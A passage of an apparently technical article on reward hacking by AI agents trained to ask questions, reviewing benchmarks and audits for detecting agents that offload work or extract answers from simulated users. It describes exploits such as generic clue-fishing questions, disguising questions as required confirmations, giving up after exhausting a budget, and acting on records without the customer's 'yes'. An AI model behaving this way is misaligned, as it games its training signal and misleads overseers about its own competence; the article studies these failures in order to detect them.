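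A limit of one message still allows answer extraction, because an agent can ask "What should the corrected code be?" in one message. It also allows work transfer if the agent needs only the name of the faulty function. An agent can also get round a limit on messages by putting more into each one. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 52.5% of messages with questions contained more than one question when there was no limit, and 64.1% did when agents had a single message. Counting each question separately, as Rajput and Vogelstein do, would stop agents from getting round the limit by combining questions.

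When an agent can ask only a few questions, generic ones can be its best choice. In a separate research test by Zhang and colleagues, the simulated user answers a broad request with the most informative clue it hasn't yet revealed. An agent trained on this test and allowed three questions could ask "Anything else you remember?" three times and get the three best clues, without working out what information it was missing.

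Zhang and colleagues exempt exchanges that company policy requires, such as identity checks, from the budget. These averaged more than three per conversation. If each also counted as 1, the savings in attention would shrink from 36–73% to 17–38%. The exemption makes sense, since an agent shouldn't have to choose between following policy and asking a useful question. But a language model decides which requests are exempt, and an agent in training might learn to word an ordinary question as a required confirmation.

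A limit on questions also doesn't stop an agent from handing the task back, and a strict limit may encourage it. In Zhang and colleagues' customer-service tests, if an agent kept trying to ask questions after reaching its limit, its message was eventually replaced with a statement that it could make no further progress. For three GPT models, this happened at a rate of 6.2% with one question allowed, 2.6% with three, and never without a limit. If a training environment gives any reward for ending an attempt this way, the agent can learn to use up its questions and then give up.

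## Rewarding only the questions that the user alone can answer

Penalties and budgets discourage questions, but an agent may still need only one to get the corrected code from the user. A builder can instead reward a question only if it settles something the agent could not have found out by working. For the broken date import, the agent would earn credit for asking which format the failing files use, but not for asking which function is at fault. It is hard to get a program to tell such questions apart. People can list the missing facts in advance, which takes a lot of work. A program can also measure how much the user's reply helped the agent, but an agent can exploit that more easily.

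### Gaps that an agent cannot search for or guess

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 300 tasks from the company Scale AI. In half of them the agent changes a real codebase, and in the other half it answers a question by writing a SQL database query. Annotators removed or obscured three to five facts in each task, 1,131 in total, and listed the answers in a registry that the agent can't see.

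About 42% of these gaps are missing values. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", which different people would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones. Every gap had to meet seven criteria:

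- it could plausibly arise in real work;
- it fits the existing task and doesn't add an odd new requirement;
- without the answer, the result would be wrong or unusable;
- it has one exact answer;
- the answer is not in the code, the tests, the database or the documents;
- there are too many plausible answers to guess or try in turn;
- its answer reveals nothing about the other gaps.

The rule against guessing excludes common defaults. A missing port number doesn't qualify if the answer is 8080, because an experienced developer would try that first. The builders also collapsed each codebase's version history, where an agent might otherwise have found the answers.

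Automated checks then kept only the tasks that reference models passed at most 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions, and that at least one model passed close to 90% of the time when given every missing fact.

The 5% limit applies to the whole task, though. If an agent can guess three of four missing facts, it still fails because of the fourth, so the task passes the check. Human reviewers, who audited each task in five or six rounds, have to catch the guessable facts. A builder could automate this by withholding one fact at a time and confirming that the agent still fails.

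Many of the gaps become visible only after the agent starts work. On the SQL tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent therefore gains little by sending a batch of questions before looking at anything.

### A user that answers only listed questions

The agent asks questions through a tool named ask_human, which gives out stored answers much as Wu and colleagues' simulator does for preferences. A language model behind the tool checks each question against the registry. The tool returns the stored answer if the question targets a listed gap, and "irrelevant question" otherwise.

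The tool also rejects broad questions, so "Anything else I should know?" would get no answer. If one question covers several gaps, the tool answers only one of them, so combining questions doesn't help.

Judged against human labels, the matching was right about 97% of the matches it accepted, but it accepted only 91% of the questions it should have. It therefore rejects about one in eleven good questions, and training would penalise the agent for asking them.

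### Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions with a measure they call Ask-F1:

precision = questions that match a listed gap / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. A simple average of the two would be 44%. Ask-F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

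As defined, though, the measure doesn't penalise repetition. An agent could ask four good questions three times each and keep perfect precision.

The results for four models follow, all in per cent. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Tasks | Passed with all facts supplied | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
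| GPT-5.3-Codex | SQL | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | SQL | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
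| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

Some models asked far too few questions. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one question per SQL task, although the average SQL task has four gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 6.6 questions, but only about a third of them matched a gap. The agent needs every fact, so even fairly high recall leaves most attempts incomplete. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 14% of the time.

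The paper's leaderboard adds six models. GPT-5.5 did best overall, passing 29% of all tasks with an Ask-F1 of 53%. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Ask-F1 is an imperfect measure of whether an agent completes its task. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models in the table but the highest pass rate. A builder should therefore report both scores.

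### Training on the questions alone

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. They didn't use Ask-F1 itself as the reward, because it gives feedback only at the end of an attempt. They used this sum:

reward = 0.3 × (questions that hit a new gap) − 0.1 × (irrelevant or repeated questions) + (gaps found / all gaps)

An agent that finds all four gaps in a task with four questions earns 1.2 + 1 = 2.2. The agent from the earlier example, which asks 50 questions, earns 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6.

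An agent can still gain reward on average by asking questions that will probably miss. In a task with four gaps, a hit adds 0.3 for the question and 0.25 for coverage, and a miss subtracts 0.1. A question with probability p of hitting therefore raises the expected reward if 0.55p > 0.1(1 − p), which holds when p is above about 15%. The threshold could be a problem early in training, because an agent whose questions hit less often than that gets more reward by staying silent, which scores 0.

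The researchers trained one model on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 unseen tasks of each kind. Each model's precision, recall and pass rate rose on the kind of task it had trained on. Each model also improved on the other kind, but by less. The paper plots these gains but does not state their size in the text. With 30 tasks, one extra pass raises the pass rate by 3.3 percentage points.

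Trinh and colleagues conclude from the transfer that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, and not just habits specific to SQL or software. They may be right, but both kinds of task use the same ask_human tool, so the model could also have learned to use that tool and keep its questions narrow. A test with a different simulated user would help separate the two explanations.

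An agent can earn this reward without finishing the task, because the reward doesn't depend on the tests. If it asks four good questions and then hands the task back, it earns 2.2, the same as an agent that also writes a correct solution. The pass rate rose anyway, presumably because the answers let the model use skills it already had. But the reward doesn't train the model to improve those skills, or even to keep them over a longer training run.

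Adding 1 for passing the tests would make finishing worth 3.2 and quitting 2.2. An agent that guessed every fact correctly and passed would still earn only 1, less than an agent that asked good questions but failed. A builder who cares mainly about finished work should therefore reduce the credit for questions.

### Comparing the answer with and without the reply

A registry is expensive to write, so other methods calculate a question's value from its effect. CIGAsk, the training method of Li and colleagues, combines the bonus for asking about ambiguous queries with a reward for what the question achieved:

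gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

P comes from a copy of the model frozen before reinforcement learning began. The program limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2.0, multiplies it by 0.3 and credits the result to that question alone.

In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks for more context, gets no useful information and gives a wrong total. The trained model asks which period the user means, the user answers 2019, and the model gives the right figure. Only the question about the period makes the correct figure much more likely, so it would get nearly all the credit.

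The gain term improved the 7-billion-parameter model's questions. On queries where the model asked a question, its answers scored 0.768 out of 1 for word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.700 without the term. Freezing the scoring model had a larger effect. When the model in training scored its own questions, the overlap score fell to 0.359, a drop that Li and colleagues attribute to the reward shifting as the model changes.

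The gain also depends on the simulator replying accurately. The researchers replaced GPT-4o, their usual simulated user, with two smaller Qwen2.5 models, each of which had the same description of what the user meant:

| Simulated user | Answer score, all queries | Ambiguous queries on which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.783 | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.677 | 46.2% |

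They then read eight ambiguous cases by hand. The 7B simulator's reply was consistent with the user's intent in all eight, but the 3B simulator's reply was consistent in only one. In one case the agent asked which expense the user meant, and the 3B model named research and development although the user meant selling and administrative costs. Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they fit the training results. When a false reply makes the correct answer less likely, the agent loses reward for a good question and learns to ask less.

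### Looking at what the agent does next

*InfoPO* calculates a gain without using the correct answer. It measures how much the reply changed the agent's next action:

gain = average over the next action's tokens of [log P(token | history with the reply) − log P(token | history without it)]

P comes from the current agent, and the text "No information found." replaces the missing reply. If the agent would have done the same thing without the reply, the gain is close to zero. The gain is also computed for tool results, so an agent can get credit for reading the code as well as for asking the user.

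This signal is most useful when every attempt in a group earns the same outcome reward and GRPO has nothing to compare. Early in the training of a 7B model, that was true of 31% of groups on ColBench and 76% on τ²-Bench. *InfoPO* therefore multiplies the information signal by a gate:

gate = 1 / (1 + exp(s/T))

where s is the standard deviation of the group's outcome rewards and T is a setting. If all attempts fail, s is 0 and the gate is 0.5. If half of them pass, s is 0.5, and with the T of 0.5 used for ColBench the gate falls to 0.27.

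The trained 7B agent passed 53.4% of the hidden tests on ColBench, compared with 45.7% for the best rival training method. Its average over 13 scores from three benchmarks was 0.455. When the researchers removed the outcome reward and kept only the information reward, the average fell to 0.312, not far above the untrained model's 0.267. That version completed 11.2% of τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, fewer than the untrained model's 14.4%. An agent rewarded only for useful information can therefore collect it without using it well.

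The paper also gives a theorem about how much information success requires. If a user has one of M equally likely intentions and the agent must identify it with an error rate of at most δ, then

total expected gain ≥ log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1)

where h(δ) = −δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ). With four possible intentions and a 10% error rate, the minimum is about 0.95. The proof uses the total change in log-probability, whereas the training reward averages it over tokens. The theorem also gives only a necessary condition. An agent that gets the corrected code from the user meets it easily.

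### Estimating a question's value before asking it

REVOIR, a value-of-information method from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, weighs the expected benefit of a question against the user's effort before the agent asks it. In the question-answering version, a language model writes five guesses at what the user means and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then proposes five questions, simulates a reply to each one under every guess, and picks the question with the highest expected answer quality after subtracting the user's effort.

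This differs from choosing the question that removes the most uncertainty. Suppose the failing import files are equally likely to come from any of ten offices, and the date format is equally likely to be day-first or month-first. Asking about the office removes more uncertainty (log 10 ≈ 2.3) than asking about the format (log 2 ≈ 0.7). But if the office doesn't affect the repair, knowing it doesn't help the agent. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time with the right format and never with the wrong one, asking about the format raises its chance of success from 35% to 70%.

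In tests on ambiguous questions with GPT-5.4-mini, where the agent's first answer ended the conversation, methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR and gave answers of about the same quality. In a simulated household, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences, and about 50% without them. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR did with the examples.

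In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering immediately than with any of the interactive methods, apparently because it listed answers to several interpretations of the question. The grader didn't penalise the extra answers. Rewarding useful questions won't lead a model to ask them if it can score higher by submitting every guess at once.

### When the simulator gives away the whole answer

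A reward for information is largest when the reply contains the solution. If the correct answer has probability p before the reply, CIGAsk's gain (before the limit applies) is at most −log p, which it reaches only if the reply makes the answer certain. The clarifier that learned to repeat generic questions exploited this kind of reward.

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 5% before the user replies. The following figures are illustrative:

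| Reply from the user | Probability afterwards | Gain | Reward without the limit | CIGAsk's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong year | 2% | −0.92 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| Repeats the request | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the right year | 60% | 2.48 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Recites the answer | 100% | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The limit on the gain removes the extra reward for extracting the answer from the user in this case, because any reply that makes the answer at least 7.4 times as likely earns the maximum. But the agent also earns reward for its final answer. Extraction therefore still has an advantage, because an agent that can copy the answer from the user's reply scores 1, while an agent that knows only the year still has to find the figure and sometimes gets it wrong.

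CIGAsk's main protection against agents asking the user for the answer is its simulator. The simulator's prompt contains the user's intended meaning but not the answer. It also forbids numbers, limits replies to 20 words and instructs the simulator to push back on vague questions. With the same reward and a simulator that had the reference solution, the agent would have a strong incentive to ask for it.

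*InfoPO*'s reward has a similar weakness. Suppose the agent's next action is a 40-token edit to the date import, and learning the format raises the probability of only two of those tokens, each from 0.1 to 0.95. The average gain in log probability is 2 × log(9.5) / 40, or about 0.11. If the simulator recites the edit and the agent copies it, the probability of every token might rise from 0.5 to 0.99, for an average gain of about 0.68, six times as much.

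The paper checked for generic questions. Among the 10% of turns with the highest gain, 58.8% were targeted clarifications and 12.4% were generic questions. This is good evidence against the exploit of earning reward with generic questions, but it doesn't rule out answer extraction, because an agent can also use a targeted question to get the solution from the user.

REVOIR's estimate depends on what the agent expects the user to know. If the agent models the user as a support worker who has never seen the code, it expects no benefit from asking for the corrected code, but if it models the user as someone who can write code, that question looks like the best one available. The method involves no training, so the agent can't gradually learn to exploit leaked answers. But training against its test simulator would be risky, because the simulator has background passages that may contain the answer,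 and it is prompted not to reveal the answer when it corrects the agent but not when it replies to a question.

HiL-Bench's rule withstands extraction better, because an agent that asks for the solution loses 0.1 and gets nothing. The rule fails if the registry contains part of the agent's work. For example, if an annotator listed the faulty function as a missing fact, the agent would earn credit for getting the user to do the debugging.

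### What each rule needs

| What earns the reward or justifies the question | What must be true of the task | What must be true of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The question matches a listed gap (HiL-Bench) | The agent can't find or guess the listed facts, and finishing earns reward too | It releases only stored facts and recognises reworded questions |
| The reply makes the correct answer more likely (CIGAsk) | There is a known answer to score, and labels show which requests are ambiguous | It knows what the user meant but not the answer, and replies accurately |
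| The reply changes the agent's next action (*InfoPO*) | The outcome reward is strong enough to keep the agent working towards the goal | It has no solution to recite |
| The expected benefit exceeds the cost (REVOIR) | The agent can judge its likely results, and the grader penalises hedged answers | It knows no more than the agent's model of the user assumes |

Of these, only HiL-Bench tests whether the agent could have completed the task without the user. A builder could add that test to the others by running each training task twice before training, once with no way to ask the user and once with all the user's private facts supplied. If the agent passes without asking, its questions deserve no credit. If it fails without the facts but passes with them, it needed those facts.

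If the model fails both with and without the facts, the task may be too hard for it, and the comparison can't show whether a question was necessary. Yet the model has the most to learn from these tasks. HiL-Bench's checks require only that some model passes when it has the facts, which suggests that a builder can run the comparison with a stronger model and then train the weaker one on the tasks that qualify.

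## Checking whether a trained agent is offloading

A builder can't tell from the pass rate whether an agent has learned to repair date imports or to get the simulated user to supply the repair. To find out, the builder has to read the conversations and rerun the agent under different conditions.

### What the task score misses

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how much an agent's score changes when a different model simulates the user. The agent was always GPT-5.5, and seven other models played the user in 375 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family, with one attempt per task. The agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 across the seven simulated users.

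They also scored the simulated users. For each task, a language model wrote about six pass/fail criteria based on the simulator's private instructions, which include a rule to give information only when the agent asks for it. A simulator passed a conversation only if it met every criterion that applied.

The simulator's pass rate often did not track the agent's score. As simulators, Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-5.4-mini each passed about 60% of conversations, but the agent scored 0.779 with Qwen3.6-35B and 0.644 with GPT-5.4-mini. On the telecom tasks, the agent scored 0.947 with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1-mini, although Sonnet passed 47% of those conversations and GPT-4.1-mini passed 74%. Across all tasks, the simulator broke at least one of its rules in 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded.

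Premature disclosure was the most common failure, with 480 cases. In one telecom conversation, the user opens by giving a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to ask for. For each simulator and type of task, the researchers compared the agent's pass rate in conversations with and without this failure. With premature disclosure, the pass rate was only 4 percentage points lower on average, and 3 points higher in the median comparison. Goal deviation means that the user stops early, gives up on its goal or accepts an outcome it should refuse. It occurred only 134 times, but the pass rate was 52 points lower in conversations where it did.

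A builder who chose a simulator by looking at the agent's pass rate would therefore notice goal deviation but miss most leaks. The leaks' small effect on pass rate doesn't show that they are harmless in training. GPT-5.5 could presumably have asked for most of the leaked facts, so getting them early saved it a step but didn't change the outcome. In successful conversations, it made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the simulated user disclosed too much. An agent in training would get full reward for these shorter attempts and might learn to gather less information, though Jain and Sandhu did not train an agent to test this.

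The leaked facts also came from a customer's private instructions, which contain no finished solution, so a simulator that gave the agent the corrected date import could raise the pass rate far more. The comparison is only a correlation, since simulators may leak more on some tasks than on others.

### Successes with a user who broke the rules

In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found rule-breaking by the simulated user in a larger share of the agent's successes. Their simulator, ARGUS, keeps a list of the user's unfinished goals, which a language model updates at each turn before writing the reply. The simulated user broke at least one rule in between 48.1% and 60.6% of the agent's successes with five other simulator designs, compared with 33.6% with ARGUS.

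A conversation counts as a violation in these percentages if the simulator fails any of 12 checks. The checks also cover invented facts, formatting errors and stopping too early, so the percentages are not leak rates. The check closest to measuring leaks covers both giving information away early and accepting options the user should have refused. On retail tasks, ARGUS failed that check in 21.7% of conversations, and the other designs failed it in 39.3% to 46.6%. The same model, Qwen3-235B, played the agent and judged the conversations.

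Zheng and colleagues warn that training agents on task success alone could lead them to exploit loopholes in the simulator. This is a reasonable inference, but they trained simulators, not agents, so they have no direct evidence for it.

A builder can look for that evidence by calculating the share of successful conversations that contain a violation at several points during training. If the tasks and the simulator stay the same and the share rises, the agent has probably started to provoke the violations. Discarding every conversation with a violation and reporting the pass rate on the rest is less useful because it also removes the conversations in which the agent exploited the simulator.

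The checks must be able to detect a leak. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users. One user stated all its requirements at the start, and another diagnosed problems and suggested fixes. Three existing sets of metrics detected only five or six of the ten faults, and their combined scores were higher for users told to approve broken work than for normal ones. The researchers' own metrics detected all ten, but the researchers had designed them after seeing these gaps. A builder can run a small version of this test by telling the simulator to name the faulty function whenever the agent mentions the code, then confirming that the measured leak rate rises.

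### An audit of 1,334 answers

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, checked whether agents they had trained were exploiting the simulator that plays the user. The agent, Qwen3-8B, gets an incomplete request for an image, asks the simulator questions and then writes a full description. The simulator has the complete description in its prompt. The reward is the share of the missing details that the agent's description includes.

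One version of the agent trained with a patient user who answered every question, and another trained with an impatient user who could stop early. When tested with a patient user and allowed one question per missing detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details, the patient-trained version 78.2%, and the impatient-trained version 76.4%.

Only the user can supply the missing details in this task, so the agent has no debugging to hand over. The exploit to look for is broad questions, which Deng and colleagues' clarifier learned to ask. To guard against this, the simulator's instructions require it to give one detail at a time and deflect open-ended questions.

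A judge model examined 667 answers given to each trained agent:

| | Patient-trained | Impatient-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Missing details per answer | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Answers with two or more missing details | 31% | 20% |
| Details the agent asked for specifically | 18% | 15% |
| Details the agent asked for by topic | 81% | 83% |
| Details the simulator volunteered | 1% | 3% |
| Answers that deflected the question | 5% | 15% |
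| Answers that stated no preference | 15% | 17% |

M R and colleagues conclude that the agents "do not simply exploit the simulator" and mostly recover details by asking for them. The low rate of volunteered details supports this, but that rate depends on what counts as asking. A question asks for a detail "by topic" if it names the object or aspect but not the property, so "What should be included in the background?" counts as asking for every detail of the background. About four in five of the details were asked for by topic.

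The simulator also often broke its one-detail rule. If 31% of answers contained at least two details, those answers supplied at least 0.62 of the average 1.06 details per answer, more than half of what the patient-trained agent was told. Some of these violations are hard to avoid. In one of the paper's examples, a road sign shows a horse and buggy facing right, which counts as two details, but a user can hardly mention the direction without revealing the horse and buggy.

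The audit left out the untrained model, so we can't tell whether training made these fuller answers more common. Using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as both the simulator and the judge is also a weakness. Training does seem to have made the questions broader. In a separate study with people, the trained agent more often asked what "should be included" in part of the picture, while the untrained model asked narrower questions, such as what colour the lanterns were.

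Two other results support the researchers' conclusion. The impatient-trained agent got 30% fewer details per answer than the patient-trained one but almost as many in total, so the fuller answers may not have mattered much. When 76 real people answered the questions, the patient-trained agent's images matched the target better than the untrained model's, so its gains were not limited to one simulator.

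The audit shows that the simulator rarely volunteered anything off topic, but it doesn't rule out that the simulator did part of the agent's work by answering broad questions fully. To find out, the researchers could audit the untrained model with a different judge, then test the trained agents with a program that releases at most one detail per question. If recovery stayed near 78%, the agents would not have needed the fuller answers.

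### Flags for bad questions

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, offer a more detailed way to label questions. They removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks to make 285 incomplete ones, and gave five models a tool for asking the user. A judge model then checked the conversations for 21 possible faults in seven groups. These five are the most relevant to offloading, with examples for the date import:

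| Flag | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inferable information | The agent could have found the missing information by exploring | "Which folder is the import module in?" |
| Unnecessary question | The answer is already in the request | "Is the problem with importing dates?" |
| Vague question | It is too unspecific to get a usable answer | "Anything else I should know?" |
| Compound question | It combines questions that the agent should ask separately | "Which format, which customers, and since when?" |
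| Redundant question | The agent has already asked it or been told the answer | "And which format was that again?" |

Among attempts where the agent asked at least one question, the judge faulted the phrasing of questions in 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's attempts and 97% of GPT-5.2's, mainly because the agents asked compound questions. It found excessive asking in 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's attempts and 38% of GPT-5.2's.

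The group totals are a poor measure of offloading. For example, the group for badly targeted questions covers both asking for information the agent could have inferred and failing to ask about something critical. An agent that offloads too much and one that asks too little could get the same total, so a builder should report each flag separately.

The flags also don't cover every kind of offloading. The flag for inferable information covers only facts that the researchers removed from the request. If a bug report never named the faulty function, there was no such fact to remove, so the flag could miss the question "Which function is at fault?" No flag covers asking for the solution itself. A builder would need to add one flag for requests for findings the agent could produce with its own tools, and another for requests for the finished work.

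### Reading the conversations

The builder can take a random sample of successes from both the trained agent and the untrained model, using conversations saved from training or testing, and label each question as a clarifying question, work transfer, answer extraction or a generic question. If the agent offloads in 5% of its successes, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The builder can use UserVille's effort grades for some of the sorting, except where the bug report contains the answer.

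An agent that has learned honest clarification should ask more clarifying questions than the untrained model, but no more questions of other kinds. An agent that has learned to offload should ask more of those other kinds.

Labels miss cases where the user answers a fair question with more help than it asked for. To catch these, the builder can list the facts that each successful repair depended on and find where each one first appeared. For the date import, these might be the date format, the faulty function and the corrected line. In honest clarification, the user supplies the format, and the agent finds the function and writes the corrected line itself. When the agent is offloading, the function or the line first appears in a reply from the user.

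A program can search for code that appears in both the user's reply and the agent's later edit. Paraphrased hints are harder to find and require a human reader or a judge model. Tracing a hint to an edit also can't show that the agent would have failed without the hint, since the agent might have found the function itself a minute later.

### Changing the simulator

The remaining tests rerun the trained agent without further training. The untrained model should go through them too, because a change of conditions can affect any agent's score.

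If the simulator's prompt contains the reference answer, the builder can test for offloading by deleting the answer and changing nothing else. An honest agent should pass about as often as before, since the simulator can still supply the user's private facts. An offloading agent should pass much less often, and may keep asking for something the simulator no longer has. An honest agent's score could drop slightly if the simulator had been using the reference answer to judge drafts, so it's best to have a program judge them in both runs. The test can also miss offloading if the simulator is good enough at coding to work out the fix.

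The builder can also have a different model play the user, as *LOGIGEN* did. The agent's score should change by about as much as the untrained model's if it clarifies honestly, but fall further if it depends on habits that work with one simulator. The comparison with the untrained model is needed because even a better simulator can raise or lower scores. When Zheng and colleagues used Qwen3-235B to play the user, switching from an ordinary prompt to ARGUS raised the agent's success on retail tasks from 50.4% to 64.4% but lowered it on airline tasks from 47.2% to 42.4%.

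The new simulator should follow the disclosure rule more strictly than the old one, because one that leaks as readily will not expose offloading.

### Removing the reason to ask

Next, the builder can put every private fact in the request and leave the user available to answer questions. For the date import, the request would include the date format and instructions for ambiguous dates. An honest agent should then stop asking questions, apart from any confirmations that company policy requires. An offloading agent should keep asking, because it was using its questions to pass the hard part of the task to the user.

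Agents ask some needless questions only out of habit. Pu and colleagues identified tasks that agents could reliably complete even with information missing. On office tasks like these, GPT-5.2 still asked questions in 58% of attempts, compared with 74% when the missing information was essential. The system prompt included a warning that the task might be missing critical information, which probably encouraged it to ask.

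Finally, the builder can keep the complete instructions and cut off the user, for example by having the question tool always return "The user is unavailable". An agent that does the hard part itself should still pass, and should pass more often than the untrained model if training improved its repairs. An offloading agent should lose most or all of its advantage over the untrained model. If it hands back tasks that the untrained model can solve, it has also learned to give up. The builder should read some of the failures, because an agent that always had a user during training might just get stuck waiting for a reply.

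This test works only when the instructions are complete. When M R and colleagues stopped their agents from asking anything, the patient-trained version recovered 13.6% of the missing details and the untrained model 14.8%. That shows the gain came from asking, but an honest agent would also fail to guess details that only the user has. HiL-Bench ran tasks without questions to check that the tasks needed a user, whereas this test checks that the agent can manage without one.

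### A worked example

Suppose a builder trains two agents on repair tasks and tests each on 200 new ones. Agent A has learned to ask clarifying questions and make the repair itself, while agent B has learned to get the fix from the simulated user. **The numbers in this table are invented.**

| Measurement (invented numbers) | Untrained model | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with the training simulator | 30% | 62% | 64% |
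| Questions that ask for the agent's own work | 10% | 6% | 55% |
| Successes in which a reply supplied part of the fix | 8% | 5% | 70% |
| Pass rate with the reference answer removed | 29% | 60% | 36% |
| Pass rate with a different simulator | 26% | 57% | 43% |
| Questions per task with complete instructions | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Pass rate with complete instructions and no user | 48% | 68% | 47% |

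The builder would choose agent B by pass rate alone, but its 2-point lead is well within the margin of error, which is about 7 points either way for a pass rate near 60% on 200 tasks. B's 28-point drop when the reference answer is removed is far too large to be chance. The last row shows that training improved agent A's code repair, raising its pass rate 20 points above the untrained model's, but did not improve agent B's.

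Real agents will often give mixed results. If the pass rate falls with a different simulator but holds when the reference answer is removed, the agent may just be used to how one model words its replies. If the agent keeps asking questions despite complete instructions but passes easily without a user, it is wasting the user's time but can do the work. If replies often contain part of the fix but removing the reference answer doesn't lower the pass rate, the simulator is leaking help that the agent doesn't need yet. The builder should still fix that leak before training further, because the agent could learn to rely on it.

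## Keeping useful questions and testing with real people

Most ways of preventing offloading discourage asking, so they can also teach an agent to stop asking altogether. Such an agent would guess the date format, change customers' records without approval, or tamper with tests it couldn't pass. HiL-Bench found that some released models already ask too little. A builder therefore has to check for both offloading and asking too little, with real people as well as simulators.

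### A missing "yes"

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, measured one form of this in customer-service agents. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on τ²-Bench's retail tasks with a cooperative simulated customer. When the customer's "yes" to a proposed change didn't reach the agent, the untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. The trained model went ahead 78% of the time.

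The reward probably explains this. As in τ-bench, the grader doesn't check for confirmation, and a simulated customer who wants a return will nearly always confirm it, so the agent gets no extra reward for waiting for the answer.

A builder could make confirmation matter by having the simulated customer sometimes decline, perhaps because the refund would go to the wrong card. An agent that didn't wait for the customer's answer would fail those tasks. The grader could also withhold the reward whenever the agent changes the database without a "yes" in the conversation.

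### Training with users who leave things out

Another possible remedy is to train the agent with a less helpful customer. Bao and colleagues did this without changing what the customer knew. A program replaced randomly chosen sentences in the customer simulator's replies with a marker meaning "inaudible", but left the opening request intact. The simulator still received its own replies in full, so it behaved like a customer who believed he had been clear.

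The researchers trained agents with GRPO on τ²-Bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. The table shows success rates in per cent for the 4B model.

| Customer in training | τ²-Bench, complete replies | τ²-Bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, complete replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Complete replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
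| 40% of sentences masked | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Training on incomplete replies did not make the agent better at handling them. Mixing complete and incomplete replies, or masking more sentences as training went on, didn't help beyond the variation between runs. On τ²-Bench, the agent trained on incomplete replies also made customers talk more. When nothing was masked, its customers used 28.7 sentences per conversation, compared with 19.1 for the agent trained on complete replies.

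Bao and colleagues added a prompt telling the agent that the customer's reply might be incomplete. The agent then asked five times as often after a masked reply, but its success rate barely changed.

They also copied 150 ToolWOZ conversations at places where masking seemed to have removed a needed detail, and continued each copy in several ways. Restoring the lost reply raised the average reward by 11 points. Asking once for it to be repeated recovered 41% of that gain, while asking whenever anything was masked recovered only 12%. The researchers later found that 45 of the 150 places were wrongly labelled. On the other 105, asking once recovered 25%. The exact share is uncertain, but asking at the right moment seems to help more than asking whenever something is masked.

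Rewarding such questions failed too, as success on new tasks did not improve. The researchers added 0.1 to the reward when the agent tried to recover missing information. About 36% of these bonuses went to routine questions asked after the customer's opening message.

Their own method, STAGPO, gives credit to single turns. Before each action, the agent writes a note of what the task requires, what is still missing and what it has tried. A program then finds turns from different attempts at the same task whose notes describe the same situation, and compares how those attempts ended:

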